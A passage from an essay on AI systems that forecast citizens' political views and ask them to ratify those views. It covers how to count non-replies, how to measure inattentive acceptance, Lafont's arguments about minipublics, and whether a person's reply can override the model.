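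How the aggregator counts people who do not reply matters a great deal. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people, of whom 120 accept the view it attributes to them, 80 amend or refuse it, and 800 ignore the message. If silence counts as acceptance, 92% have ratified their views. Among those who replied the figure is 60%, and among everyone it is 12%. People often stay with the default, which is why automatic enrolment puts so many more of them into workplace pensions. Counting silence as acceptance would therefore present forecasts of people's views as views they had ratified. Only the 120 people who said yes have ratified anything, and the aggregator should report them separately.

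Those who do reply may not be paying attention. Joan could tap "accept" on the bus to clear the notification. She could also accept because the message expresses the view more elegantly than she could, so her approval, like approval of the Habermas Machine's statements, may show only that she liked the writing.

An experiment could estimate how many people accept whatever they receive. Researchers would send some people the view that the model attributes to them and send others, chosen at random, the opposite view. They would warn everyone in advance that some messages would be wrong, and correct them afterwards. Let *c* be the share who accept any message, and let *a* be the share of the remaining people for whom the model is right. If these remaining people accept only a correct message, the acceptance rates are

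real forecast: *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

opposite view: *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)

and the two add up to 1 + *c*. Suppose that 80% accept the real forecast and 60% accept the opposite. Then *c* is 0.4, so two people in five would accept anything, and *a* is about 0.67. The model is right about only two-thirds of the people who read the message properly, although 80% ratified it.

People would find it harder to agree without reading if they had to choose between two or three statements without being told which one the model predicts. The aggregator could also phone a random sample of those who accepted and ask them to explain in their own words what they agreed to and what they would have to give up.

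A deeper objection is that ratification is either uninformed or unnecessary. Lafont describes how supporters of binding minipublics argue the first half of this. They say that if voters who know nothing about a minipublic's deliberations must approve its recommendation, the final decision depends on raw opinion again and the benefits of deliberation disappear. The same could happen if Joan rejects a forecast of her informed view without having the information. But if she studies the tax carefully before replying, she has reflected for herself, and the aggregator could have asked her what she thought.

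Checking a suggestion can take less work than starting from nothing, so the second half of the argument is not entirely right. Joan may find it easier to correct a draft tax return than to fill in a blank one. Similarly, a forecast could point her to the consideration most likely to change her mind. Suppose she opposes the defence tax, but the model predicts that she would support it if health spending were protected. The aggregator could ask her about that condition and explain how the government would meet it. This resembles Lafont's advisory use of minipublics, since the forecast gives Joan a reason to reconsider and leaves the conclusion to her. But it saves her little of the effort Yankelovich cared about, because she still has to weigh losing £170 against what the money would buy.

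The first half is less of a problem when the purpose is to authorise a decision. In that case, a careless ratification has the same standing as a careless vote, provided Joan had a fair opportunity to learn about the tax and knew how her reply would be used. But it isn't evidence of her considered judgment, and an aggregator that reported it as such would mislead the government.

Ratifying a view is also different from accepting the result. Joan may confirm that she opposes the tax and then be in the minority. Her confirmation shows that the aggregator represented her correctly, but it does not commit her to the decision. That would require a fair procedure for combining views, one that she and her fellow citizens could choose and change.

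Her reply must also be able to override the model. If she could amend the message but the system still counted her as 70% in favour, as it would in Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy, the amendment would have no effect. Nor would refusing to have any view attributed to her, if the aggregator filled the gap with the average for women of her age and income. To respect her refusal, the aggregator would have to leave her out and report how many people had refused.
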